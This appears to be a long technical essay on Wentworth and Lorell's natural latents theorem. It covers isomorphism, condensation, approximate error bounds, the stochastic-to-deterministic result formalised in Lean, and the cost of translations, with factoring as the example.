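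A one-to-one translation need not even be continuous. Suppose each spin in a collection has a lower and an upper energy level. If the share of spins in the upper level rises slightly, from 49.9 to 50.1 percent, Alice's temperature goes from about 250 to about −250 in suitable units, passing through infinity. Bob's inverse temperature moves only from 0.004 to −0.004.

Carol can recover some of the information missing from her index. Each of her labels comes with a probability distribution over the states of the chunks, so she can order the labels by the average kinetic energy of the molecules. She can also work out how easily she could tell two settings apart using one chunk. A chunk of $N$ atoms in a simple gas gives the temperature with a typical error of $T\sqrt{2/3N}$, so a difference of 1 K at 200 K is as easy to detect as 1.5 K at 300 K. All three agents get the same answer, and it matches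 neither Alice's spacing nor Bob's. But this uses numerical structure in the observables that the theorem ignores. It also works only if the readings for different settings overlap a little, which they never do when the natural latent is exact.

### Isomorphism as preserved structure

Mathematicians usually mean more by "isomorphic" than Wentworth and Lorell do. Chen (2024) explains in *Symmetries as Isomorphisms* that an isomorphism is a map that preserves structure, and that descriptions related by a symmetry are typically not isomorphic in this sense. For example, adding the same velocity to every particle in a Newtonian world is a symmetry, but in general no rotation or shift of space turns the old velocities into the new ones.

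Whether two descriptions are isomorphic depends on how much structure we include in them. Two gauge-related potentials are not isomorphic if we treat them as ordinary fields on spacetime. Physicists can instead attach a circle to each point of spacetime and treat the potential as a rule for how neighbouring circles line up. A gauge change then rotates the circles, so the two potentials are isomorphic.

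One can also go the other way and simply declare more maps to be isomorphisms. Chen's example is the plane of number pairs. If every invertible linear map counts, only the structure of a vector space is left, because the declaration shears away everything that those maps fail to preserve, such as lengths. For temperature, the choices look like this:

| Relabellings that count as harmless | What they all preserve | Example |
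|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | Ratios | Kelvin to Rankine |
| The same, and adding a constant | Ratios of differences | Kelvin to Fahrenheit |
| Any increasing function | Order | $T$ to $T^2$ |
| Any one-to-one function | Which settings are the same | $T$ to Carol's index |

The theorem about natural latents belongs in the last row, the weakest of the four.

Philosophers have argued over this kind of declaration. The philosopher Neil Dewar uses the term "external sophistication" for treating symmetry-related descriptions "as if" they were isomorphic. Critics find this opaque because it doesn't show what internal structure is left. Chen makes the procedure rigorous using category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them, but denies that two theories must be equivalent if their categories of models are. Isomorphic latents fall far short of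 Chen's standard for equivalence. Wentworth and Lorell do improve on a bare declaration by proving that the labels match.

In the T-duality example, the two laboratories' natural latents would still be isomorphic if Bob gave the four pairs of radii random serial numbers. The real dictionary also matches every mass and interaction. The theorem doesn't require that match, so the isomorphism alone can't be what makes T-duality impressive.

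### Merged, or just not covered?

The theorem does not merge details that the latents leave out, such as the detailed state of the gas between Alice's two chunks, which neither chunk reveals. A cubic centimetre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ molecules, and specifying their exact state takes more than $10^{20}$ bits, of which the natural latent accounts for 6.64.

Suppose Alice thinks the gas between the chunks consists of molecules and Bob thinks it is a continuous fluid. If both of their latents explain the dependence between the chunks, the temperature is a function of each latent, as with the metal sample, but the theorem doesn't identify the molecules with the fluid. Bob can add any surplus to his model, as long as someone could still compute Alice's natural latent from it. Like the molecules, most latents in a physical theory belong to one place or process, and not all of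 the chosen observables reveal them.

Two agents who agree about the chunks can also disagree about observables that someone adds later. Suppose there is a dish of water in the container. Alice expects it to be frozen at 273 kelvin and below, while Bob thinks the water is salty and expects ice only at 250 and below. Their latents over the gas still match perfectly, but they make opposite predictions about the dish at 23 of the 100 settings. So although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents can carry old concepts into new theories, the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly.

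Including the dish can leave the three observables without a natural latent even if Alice and Bob agree about it. Suppose both accept 273 kelvin, and the dish's record shows only "frozen" or "not frozen". Anything that each of the three observables reveals is then a function of that record, which carries at most 0.83 bits. It leaves 5.82 bits of dependence between the two chunks, so the three observables together have no natural latent. Yet the obvious description, in which all three share one fact and the chunks share a further one, seems fine.

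### Condensation: comparing whole systems of latents

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation can handle this case. It uses a system of latents instead of a single one and gives each latent a scope, the set of observables it helps to produce. With three observables there are seven possible scopes, some of which may have no latent. The latents whose scopes include an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it.

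Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). To answer a question about some of the words, we read every latent whose scope overlaps them. Here are the bits read under three filing systems:

| Question about | Information in the words | Each word filed whole | Topic filed under all three | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 |
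|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The other systems overpay because they store the topic more than once. Formally, write $\Lambda_B$ for the latent with scope $B$, and $\Lambda_{\supsetneq B}$ for all the latents whose scopes contain $B$ and more besides. The score for a set $A$ of observables is

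$$\sum_{B \cap A \neq \varnothing} H(\Lambda_B \mid \Lambda_{\supsetneq B}) \;\ge\; H(X_A)$$

A condensation is perfect if the two sides are equal for every set $A$. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) reports Eisenstat's proof that this happens exactly when two conditions hold. Every latent must be a function of each single observable in its scope, and the latents must satisfy the independence relations of a network in which wider scopes feed into narrower ones. These conditions are closely related to redundancy and mediation. With two observables, a perfect condensation exists only if an exact natural latent exists.

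The gas and the dish have a perfect condensation. The scope of "frozen or not" is all three observables, the scope of the temperature is the two chunks, and the scope of each chunk's remaining detail is that chunk alone.

Eisenstat's agreement theorem compares any two perfect condensations of the same observables. Let $\Lambda_{\supseteq A}$ be the latent with scope $A$ together with all those above it. Then

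$$H(\Lambda_{\supseteq A} \mid \Lambda'_{\supseteq A}) = H(\Lambda'_{\supseteq A} \mid \Lambda_{\supseteq A}) = 0 \quad\text{for every } A$$

The guarantee covers each piece together with everything above it, which Kirchner calls "cumulative" agreement, so the individual pieces need not be isomorphic. Suppose Alice files the full temperature under the two chunks. Bob files "frozen or not" at the top, so under the chunks he files only the temperature's rank within the frozen or unfrozen group. His "fifth coldest" means 204 kelvin if the dish is frozen and 278 if it isn't. Bob's two pieces together determine Alice's temperature, but someone who has only the rank needs another 0.52 bits on average to find it.

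Once the latents above a piece are known, Alice's and Bob's versions of it determine each other, so the relabelling between them can differ for each value of those higher latents. This is similar to gauge freedom, in which the change of description can vary from point to point, except that the relabelling depends on other latents rather than on position in space.

Gillen and Chiang derive the uniqueness of natural latents as a special case. Given two natural latents over the same observables, they turn each into a condensation. They place the natural latent at the top scope, which contains all the observables, put each whole observable at its own scope, and leave every other scope empty. Both condensations are perfect, so the agreement theorem applies. Because there are no latents above the top scope, each natural latent must be a function of the other alone.

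Collecting every latent that contributes to more than one observable gives a weak natural latent, which we can recover from all but one of the observables. In the example, this is the temperature, which any two of the three records determine but the dish alone does not. A natural latent in the usual sense exists over a subset of the observables when nothing narrower is shared within that subset, as with the two chunks.

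Condensation thus covers much more of a theory than a single natural latent does. A perfect condensation also cannot include the ghost's location or a random zero of potential, because every latent must be a function of some observable. Condensation adds scope to the comparison, meaning which observables each latent is about. It adds nothing about distances or laws, so Carol's index would work in a condensation as well as the kelvin scale.

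### Does the observer choose the abstraction?

Everything so far takes the observables as given. *Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) challenges this assumption. It argues against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same abstractions. Harwood argues that when minds do converge, it is almost entirely because they have similar sensors, surroundings, limits and goals.

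Two systems can have different sensors. Harwood imagines one system with a colour camera and another with a black-and-white camera, so that the second system never forms the concept "blue". They don't share observables, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but it still helps relate their latents. Suppose two patches of a photograph each reveal a car's paint, which is equally likely to be red, blue, yellow or white, and the second camera shows red and blue as dark and the others as bright. The colour system's natural latent carries 2 bits and the other system's carries 1. Each grey patch is a function of the corresponding colour patch, so any latent that makes the colour patches independent also makes the grey ones independent. If both systems agree about the grey pictures, "dark or bright" must then be a function of the colour system's latent. Translation therefore works only from the finer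 sensor to the coarser one.

Harwood's argument about goals uses a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another earns points for making a black square in the middle with a white rim. Both players see the same pixels, but they find it useful to divide up the grid in different ways.

If the pixels of the random starting grid are independent, the natural latent of its left and right halves is a constant, and neither player's concept is natural. Suppose an onlooker sees a finished grid without knowing which player made it. Either half is enough to tell, so "who played" is a natural latent of one bit. A commenter on Harwood's post similarly points out that once both players share a board, each needs the other's concepts to predict it. Goals can create natural latents by leaving traces in the data. But Harwood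 is right that the theorem doesn't cover which concepts a player will form, only what one could compute from a player's latent if that latent explains the data.

Wentworth answered in the comments that sensors need not be similar, although very different ones make convergence harder. Humans can't see radio waves but found the concept useful once they became capable enough. He also accepted that a failure to converge under different goals or limits would count against the hypothesis. Such a failure would not count against the theorem, which assumes agreement about the observables and does not predict anything about minds. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, describes both theories as similarly conditional, since they assume that two agents share a few variables, such as instrument readings, and derive further shared concepts from them.

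Another commenter suggests that the metre is not a natural abstraction but distance is, since other cultures measured in cubits. The claim about the metre fits the theorem well, but the claim about distance goes beyond what the theorem provides. A scrambled index of lengths would be isomorphic to distance, yet nobody could tell from it that one road is twice as long as another.

### Does the scale choose it?

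Temperature also depends on scale. A single molecule's speed reveals almost nothing about the temperature of the gas. At 250 kelvin, a chunk of 100 atoms gives the temperature to within about 20 kelvin, and a chunk of a million to within about 0.2. One could object that temperature is natural only for observers of roughly our size, and that physics doesn't determine how finely to divide the gas.

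The objection is right that Alice, who treats single molecules as her observables, finds no useful natural latent, while Bob finds one in the same gas by using large chunks. This is a smaller problem for translation than it seems. If all the molecules are independent given some latent in Alice's model, Bob's chunks are also independent given that latent, because each chunk is a collection of molecules. Bob's temperature must then be a function of her latent.

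A related complaint is that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a gas it reflects the motion of molecules, but an oven full of radiation may contain no molecules. The theorem still applies, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ need not be the same kind of thing. If $X_1$ is a chunk of gas and $X_2$ is the radiation in equilibrium with it, the temperature can be determined from either, and it also accounts for the dependence between them.

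The objection is stronger where theories at different scales predict different data. Ray optics describes light well when the wavelength is very short, but it predicts infinite brightness where rays focus, while wave optics predicts fringes of finite brightness. Two physicists using these theories would assign different distributions to what a camera would record there, so the theorem guarantees nothing about their concepts in that region.

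The hardest objection to answer is that choosing which properties to compare may presuppose the abstraction they were supposed to explain. A reader commenting on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier post on the theory, points out that we know to compare fur, bark or genomes only because we already have some idea of what dogs and trees are like. Agents can sometimes avoid this circularity with a crude split, such as the left and right halves of a picture, but it may miss what they are looking for.

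Kirchner ran into this problem when he looked for concepts shared between word positions in text, using features extracted from small language models. He found some in the first eight words of children's stories, including one for "once upon a time there was a". In random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than treating each word separately. He blames his choice of word positions as the observables and thinks ordinary text probably needs a different split, perhaps into grammatical phrases.

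## What happens when the translation is only approximate?

The temperature of a gas and the bias of a die satisfy the two conditions only roughly, as do nearly all latents for real data. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem still covers them, because they proved it with an allowance for error. If Bob's latent falls slightly short of mediation and Alice's falls slightly short of the redundancy condition, his latent leaves only a little uncertainty about hers. (Worked examples without a named source again follow from the definitions.)

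### The error bound

Each error is a number of bits. The mediation error of Bob's latent $\Lambda$ is $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the dependence between the observables that it leaves unexplained. The redundancy errors of Alice's latent $\Lambda'$ are $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$, the bits that someone with one observable still needs to specify it. What remains after translation is at most the sum of all three:

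$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives this from standard entropy inequalities, without diagrams. One way to do it starts by splitting the leftover uncertainty into a part that $X_1$ would remove and a part that it would not:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_1)$$

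The last term is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$, because extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty. For the other term, we can put $X_2$ next to $\Lambda'$, which can only increase the information about $X_1$:

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_2; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

Adding the pieces gives the bound. The same post points out that the steps work almost unchanged if we replace entropy with the length of the shortest program that outputs a particular value. That version suits anyone who objects to putting latents from two models into one joint distribution.

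Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The observables are two batches of 1,000 flips each. The latent $\Lambda'$ is the median of the first batch, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines $\Lambda'$ exactly, while the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. A batch locates the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so for roughly 6 percent of coins either side could come up more often, and each of those coins contributes about one bit.

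Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice and conclude that someone who knows the bias needs at most about 0.12 bits to specify the median. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits, an improvement Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise.

None of this requires the median to be natural. It leaves about 2.9 bits of dependence between the batches, because "mostly heads" covers both a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time and one that lands heads 90 percent of the time. If both latents are approximately natural, the bound applies in both directions, so they are approximately isomorphic.

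### Errors add along a chain

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about one pair of instruments and Bob and Carol agree about another, but Alice and Carol have no instruments in common. Carol can then reach Alice's latent only by way of Bob's. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the three latents in a joint model,

$$H(A \mid C) \le H(A \mid B) + H(B \mid C)$$

Carol could first work out Bob's latent, which takes $H(B \mid C)$ further bits, and then Alice's, which takes at most $H(A \mid B)$ more.

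If ten people pass on a single fair bit and each accidentally flips it with probability 1 percent, the error at each step is 0.081 bits, so the bound for the whole chain is 0.81 bits. The true error is 0.44 bits, since a later flip sometimes undoes an earlier one. With thirteen people, the bound exceeds one bit and no longer guarantees anything.

Exact translations add nothing to the sum. A chain of them, such as T-duality applied to a radius, then a change of units, then another relabelling, loses no information however long it gets. If the people at the two ends share a pair of observables, they can apply the theorem directly to that pair and ignore everyone in between.

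### Why exact natural latents are fragile

Let $X_1$ be a fair bit and $X_2$ a copy that flips with probability 1 percent. All four pairs of values can occur, so there is no exact natural latent.

Yet $X_1$ itself comes very close. It mediates exactly, it determines itself, and someone who has only $X_2$ needs

$$H(X_1 \mid X_2) = -0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

to specify it. $X_2$ is an equally good latent. If Alice uses $X_1$ and Bob uses $X_2$, the bound allows 0.081 bits of leftover uncertainty, and that is exactly how much there is. If Bob uses a constant instead, he leaves 0.919 bits of dependence unexplained. The bound then allows 0.919 + 0.081 bits, which is the full one bit of uncertainty about Alice's latent. So nobody can lower the three-term bound in general.

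Approximate natural latents like this one are common, and Wentworth and Lorell describe a general way they arise over time. In some random processes, one part almost never changes over a long period while another becomes thoroughly mixed. We can then determine the slow part from either the starting state or the ending state, and the two states are nearly independent once we know it. An example would be a memory chip that holds a bit for years while its atoms jostle.

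For the noisy copy, we can make every error as small as we like by reducing the chance of a flip. With continuous readings we can't. Suppose two instruments give bell-curve readings with correlation $\rho$, each a mixture of one hidden signal and its own independent noise. The signal is an exact mediator. But after Alice has read her instrument, Bob's reading still adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho) \text{ bits}$$

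of information about the signal. (This is the error in stochastic redundancy. Under the deterministic definition one would have to round the signal first, as an exact real number takes infinitely many bits.) As the instruments come to agree almost perfectly, this error rises towards half a bit.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* left open whether some other latent could do better. Its sequel, from July 2026, gives the full trade-off between the two kinds of error, using a formula that the information theorists Sula and Gastpar had proved. If we allow a latent to leave a correlation $r$ between the readings, the best achievable redundancy error for each instrument is

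$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}$$

For two instruments with a correlation of 0.8, which share 0.737 bits, the options look like this:

| Latent | Dependence left unexplained | Redundancy error per instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mediator | 0 | 0.424 |
| Slightly relaxed mediator | 0.050 | 0.258 |
| Balanced | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Constant | 0.737 | 0 |

The redundancy error falls fastest when the latent first leaves some of the dependence unexplained. Leaving 7 percent unexplained lowers the redundancy error by 39 percent. But no latent gets both errors below 0.159 bits, and this floor rises to 0.208 bits as the correlation approaches 1. The floor drops to zero only when the readings are identical, because either reading can then serve as the latent.

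The floor is small compared with the information the instruments share. At a correlation of 0.999, they share 4.48 bits, and the balanced error is 0.207 bits. The coin example has a similar residual error. A second batch of flips doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds about half a bit of information about the bias whether a batch has a thousand flips or a million. The two digital voltmeters did not have this problem because their noise affected only the decimal digit and never the whole number of volts.

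### What a small entropy can hide

In a footnote, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* says that "approximately determined" means only that the conditional entropy is low, which may or may not imply a function that gives the right answer with high probability. For latents with finitely many values, low conditional entropy does imply such a function. The best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits, so at 0.058 bits it is wrong at most 2.9 percent of the time.

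Entropy doesn't measure how much the wrong guesses matter, though. Suppose Alice does half of her string calculations on a circle of radius 2 and half on its dual of radius 1/2, and Bob has to infer from her notes which one she used. If he picks the wrong side once in 1,000 cases, whichever side she used, the uncertainty left about her choice is only

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

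In those cases he reads "momentum 1, winding 0" on the wrong circle and gets a squared mass of 4 instead of 0.25, ignoring oscillations. With radii of 5 and 1/5 he would be wrong by a factor of 625, but the entropy would still be 0.011 bits. Getting accurate numbers therefore requires a separate limit on the size of the errors.

A loose tolerance can also allow gauge-variant quantities to count as natural. Suppose Bob normally sets the left terminal of his circuit to 0, but once in 1,000 calculations he uses one of the other seven values at random. Neither meter reveals when he has done this, so the left potential fails the exact redundancy condition, but by only 0.014 bits. Someone who accepts latents with errors up to 0.02 bits would accept Bob's pair of potentials as natural, although they are not gauge-invariant.

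The reverse problem occurs with large latents, where a translation that rarely fails can still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a latent contains a million bits and its translation fails completely once in 1,000 cases, about 1,000 bits of uncertainty remain on average. The most serious known problem with the approximate theorem also involves rare failures and enormous latents.

### Nearly the same predictions, entirely different latents

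The bound allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. One contributor to the online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper acknowledges this limitation. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* explains why the obvious extension to approximate agreement is false.

The counterexample uses a communication channel whose input $X_1$ and output $X_2$ are a million bits each. A working channel outputs a perfect copy of a random input, while a broken one outputs random bits that are independent of the input. Alice is nearly sure that the channel works, and Bob that it is broken. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion.

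We can measure how much their predictions differ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}$. This is the average number of bits of evidence that data drawn from one distribution provide for that distribution over the other. Alice's probability for the data is about $2^{50}$ times Bob's when the data are a perfect copy, and Bob's is about $2^{50}$ times Alice's when they don't match. The divergence is therefore about 50 bits in both directions, which is tiny compared with the two million bits of data.

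| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour | Output copies input | Output unrelated to input |
| Approximate natural latent | The input, $X_1$ | A constant |
| Information in the latent | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Mediation error | 0 | about $10^{-9}$ bits |
| Largest redundancy error | about $10^{-9}$ bits | 0 |

The errors come from the rejected hypothesis. In Bob's model, the observables share a million bits with probability $2^{-50}$, so on average they share just under a billionth of a bit. In Alice's model, the output fails to reveal the million-bit input with the same probability. The two latents differ by a million bits, yet both are natural to an accuracy that no experiment could improve on.

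For a channel of $n$ bits and a rejected hypothesis of probability $2^{-k}$, the errors are about $n/2^k$ and the divergence is about $k$, but the latents differ by $n$ bits. If we set $n = 2^{k/2}$ and let $k$ grow, the errors shrink to zero while the gap between the latents grows exponentially in the divergence. So there can be no bound that makes a small divergence between two agents imply a small difference between their natural latents.

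Readers of the post disagreed about whether this is a defect. One argued that small updates should often change people's concepts drastically. For example, a short paper reporting a decisive experiment on the brain might lead researchers to replace their whole account of neural activity, even though the paper contains far less information than a brain. Another expected such sudden changes at something like a phase transition and hoped only that these points would be rare. A third doubted that a sensible agent would derive one latent from the mixture at all, since people with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a separate set of concepts for each and weigh the hypotheses against each other.

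These replies are persuasive about the channel. Fifty bits is as much evidence as fifty heads in a row would be that a coin is two-headed, so Alice and Bob do not nearly agree in any everyday sense. But the replies don't restore the guarantee. A scientist cannot conclude from a small KL divergence alone that a concept will carry over into a theory with slightly different predictions.

Because Alice's latent is a function of the observables, Bob can compute its redundancy errors in his own model instead of hers. For the channel, he finds that the output leaves almost a million bits of the input unknown. The three-term bound still holds in his model, but it is about a million bits, so it provides no useful guarantee. If the errors had been small, he could have used the theorem without worrying about Alice's exact probabilities.

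*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* discusses other measures of agreement but favors keeping the KL divergence because it fits into the mathematics of information and thermodynamics. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two people give to any one event, would rule out the counterexample, because for Alice and Bob it is almost 1, the maximum. If it were $t$, the conditional entropy of an $m$-bit latent could differ between their models by only about $tm$ bits, plus a small correction. A distance of a billionth would therefore be small enough for a million-bit latent, but a distance of a thousandth would allow a difference of about 1,000 bits.

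This matters for approximate dualities, such as the correspondence between a black hole's interior and the boundary theory, and for pairs of theories that agree only within some range. It doesn't affect exact dualities, in which both sides give every outcome the same probability.

### Repairing the latent by resampling

The post also tries to fix the latent instead of the measure of agreement. Alice and Bob each construct a latent by resampling, which means drawing a new value for each observable from its distribution given all the others. With two observables, the latent is a new $X_1$ drawn given the original $X_2$, and a new $X_2$ drawn given the original $X_1$.

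In Alice's model of the channel, each fresh value has a $2^{-50}$ chance of being noise and otherwise equals the real message. Bob's model swaps these probabilities. Alice's latent still carries about a million bits more information about the data than Bob's does. But given the same value of the latent, their predictions about the data now differ by only about 100 bits on average, measured by the KL divergence.

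The post proves that something similar holds in general. Writing $P$ and $Q$ for Alice's and Bob's distributions and $n$ for the number of observables, the argument comes to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(P(X \mid \Lambda)\,\|\,Q(X \mid \Lambda)\big)\big] \;\le\; (n+1)\,D_{KL}\big(P(X)\,\|\,Q(X)\big)$$

where the average is over Alice's model. The original disagreement about the data counts once, and each resampled observable can add at most the same amount again. For the channel this allows 150 bits, against an actual figure of about 100.

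The post calls this bound mediocre. It worsens with each added observable, and the proof includes the disagreement about how often each value of the latent occurs, which is probably much larger than the quantity of interest. Working with a few observables at a time keeps the factor small. Even so, the result is weaker than a translation, because Alice and Bob would roughly agree on what a value of the latent means, but neither could compute the other's latent from their own.

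### From random latents to deterministic ones

Resampled latents contain random noise, as does Bob's pair of potentials when he picks the zero at random. In the exact case we can always discard this noise, because whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. Whether this also holds approximately was hard to prove. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, and on 22 August they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

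A reader of that post gave an example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. Suppose that the two signs are nearly independent given the temperature, and that once we have seen either sign, the other adds almost no information about the temperature. Then the temperature is an approximate stochastic natural latent, even though nobody can tell the exact temperature from a foggy mirror. The theorem would imply that there is another latent that either sign alone nearly determines, which is probably whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. Another reader noticed that the example works only if fog and goose pimples appear at nearly the same temperatures.

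The 2025 proof first replaced the temperature with a new value drawn from its distribution given the mirror alone, which makes one redundancy condition hold exactly. It then moved to a latent whose errors are Pareto optimal, meaning that reducing one would increase another. Finally, it merged all values of that latent that lead to the same predictions about the mirror. The merged latent is a function of the mirror, and Wentworth and Lorell calculated that its errors were at most nine times the original ones.

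Gillen and Harwood (2026) report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw in the proof while trying to improve the factor. The resampling step relied on an approximation that drops a third-order term, which need not become negligible because the probabilities it depends on can shrink along with the difference between them. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until it was clear that resampling can multiply the errors without limit. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the step and withdrew the proof.

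The flaw left open whether the theorem was true. Gillen and Harwood searched numerically for counterexamples, comparing the best deterministic latent with the best stochastic one. When each observable had two possible values, the deterministic latent's total error was at most 1.82 times the stochastic latent's. With three values, the ratio was about 1.79, apart from a few cases where the search got stuck.

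They also looked for simple deterministic latents that would always be good enough. A constant has a total error of $I(X_1; X_2)$, while a copy of one observable has a total error equal to that observable's entropy given the other. One of these options was often close to the best possible, but a commenter showed that these options alone aren't enough to prove the theorem. Suppose two strings of 2,000 random bits have the same first half and independent second halves. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but the constant and both copies each have an error of 1,000 bits.

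Gillen and Harwood wrote in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two. It took seven months. Lorell spent about a month working with language models that wrote both the argument and its formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem, which he published on 11 August, says that for any two observables with finitely many values there is a function $f$ of the data such that, for every latent $\Lambda$,

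$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid f) + H(f \mid X_1) + H(f \mid X_2) \le C\,\big[\,I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2)\,\big]$$

with $C = 1771$. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid but not that its statement is the intended one. Another researcher had already written out the conjecture in Lean by hand, however, and Lorell's proof established that version too after some small adaptations.

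Other people soon lowered the constant, first to 698 and later to 96. A formal proof shows that the best possible constant is at least 1.948, so Gillen and Harwood's 1.82 was not the worst case. Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5. There is now a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. It covers latents that each observable nearly determines by itself, latents that need all but one of the observables, and everything in between.

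The theorem is more useful when its constant $C$ is smaller. The two voltmeters share 2 bits, so a constant latent has a total error of 2 bits. If Bob's stochastic latent has a total error of 0.03 bits and $C$ is 96, the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at most 2.88 bits, and the useless constant latent already meets that bound. The bound rules out the constant latent only when Bob's error is below about 0.02 bits. With the original $C$ of 1771, his error would have to be below 0.0011 bits, and if $C$ turned out to be 2, anything below 1 bit would be enough.

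The theorem also limits only the total of the three errors. It can't be strengthened to keep the mediation error from growing while also limiting the redundancy errors. For example, a fair bit and a copy that flips with probability 10 percent share 0.531 bits. A latent that reveals the first bit 1 percent of the time, at random, and is otherwise blank explains slightly more of this shared information than a constant does, and its redundancy errors add up to only 0.0047 bits. Any deterministic latent that explains as much has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times as large, and revealing the bit even more rarely makes the ratio as large as we like. The constant's total error is still almost as low as the random latent's, at 0.531 bits compared with 0.530.

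For gauge freedom, the theorem means that random gauge choices can be stripped out of a latent at a bounded cost in total error. Suppose Bob's latent includes a random zero of potential and has a total stochastic error of $\varepsilon$. Some function $f$ of the meter readings then has a total error of at most $96\varepsilon$. Bob's latent nearly determines this function as well. Adding his mediation error to the redundancy errors of $f$ gives

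$$H(f \mid \Lambda) \le 97\,\varepsilon$$

The function $f$ depends only on the distribution of the readings, so the same $f$ works for Alice, whatever random zero she uses. Comparing stochastic latents directly required Alice's and Bob's random choices to be independent given the data. Using $f$ removes this requirement, because each latent nearly determines $f$ even if the random zeros are correlated. If the meters never misread the whole number of volts, $\varepsilon$ is zero and $f$ is the voltage.

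## What if the translation exists but is too expensive to compute?

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but they set no limit on how long it takes to compute. They promise translatability only "in principle". For most of the earlier examples this makes no difference, since Bob gets a voltage from two potentials by subtracting, and a string theorist gets the dual radius by dividing 1 by $R$. But some functions seem easy to compute in one direction and extremely hard in the other. (As before, examples and derivations without a named source follow from the published definitions.)

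### A number and its two prime factors

Suppose a machine picks two large prime numbers at random, multiplies them and sends the product $N$ to two displays, which both print it. Alice's latent is $N$. Bob's latent is the pair of primes $(p, q)$, smaller one first. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so each latent is a function of the other:

$$H(N \mid p, q) = H(p, q \mid N) = 0$$

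Either display determines both latents, and knowing either latent leaves no uncertainty about the displays. Both latents are therefore natural, and they are isomorphic. If the primes are 53 and 61, anyone can recover them from their product, 3,233, in a few minutes. If each prime has 1,024 binary digits, long multiplication takes about a million single-digit steps, while the best known method of factoring the product on an ordinary computer would take roughly $10^{35}$ steps.

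Susskind notes in *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (2020) that most researchers believe, without proof, that ordinary computers cannot factor numbers in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. A quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, but nobody has yet built the machine this would need, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026).

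What mathematicians can guarantee about factoring changed quickly in late 2026. They often express running times as

$$L_N[a] = \exp\!\big(c\,(\ln N)^a (\ln\ln N)^{1-a}\big)$$

where $c$ is a constant. Here $a = 0$ means polynomial time and $a = 1$ means time exponential in the number of digits. In October, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, proved that a method without random choices can factor $N$ in a time that grows more slowly than any fixed root of $N$. The previous guarantee for such methods was roughly the fifth root. In November, Google's AI system Cogentic proved a bound of $L[1/3]$, also without random choices. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that the best proven bound had stood at $L[1/2]$ since 1992. For a product of 2,048 binary digits, the fifth root is about $10^{123}$, $L[1/2]$ is about $10^{44}$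 and $L[1/3]$ is about $10^{35}$, using the usual constants and ignoring smaller factors.

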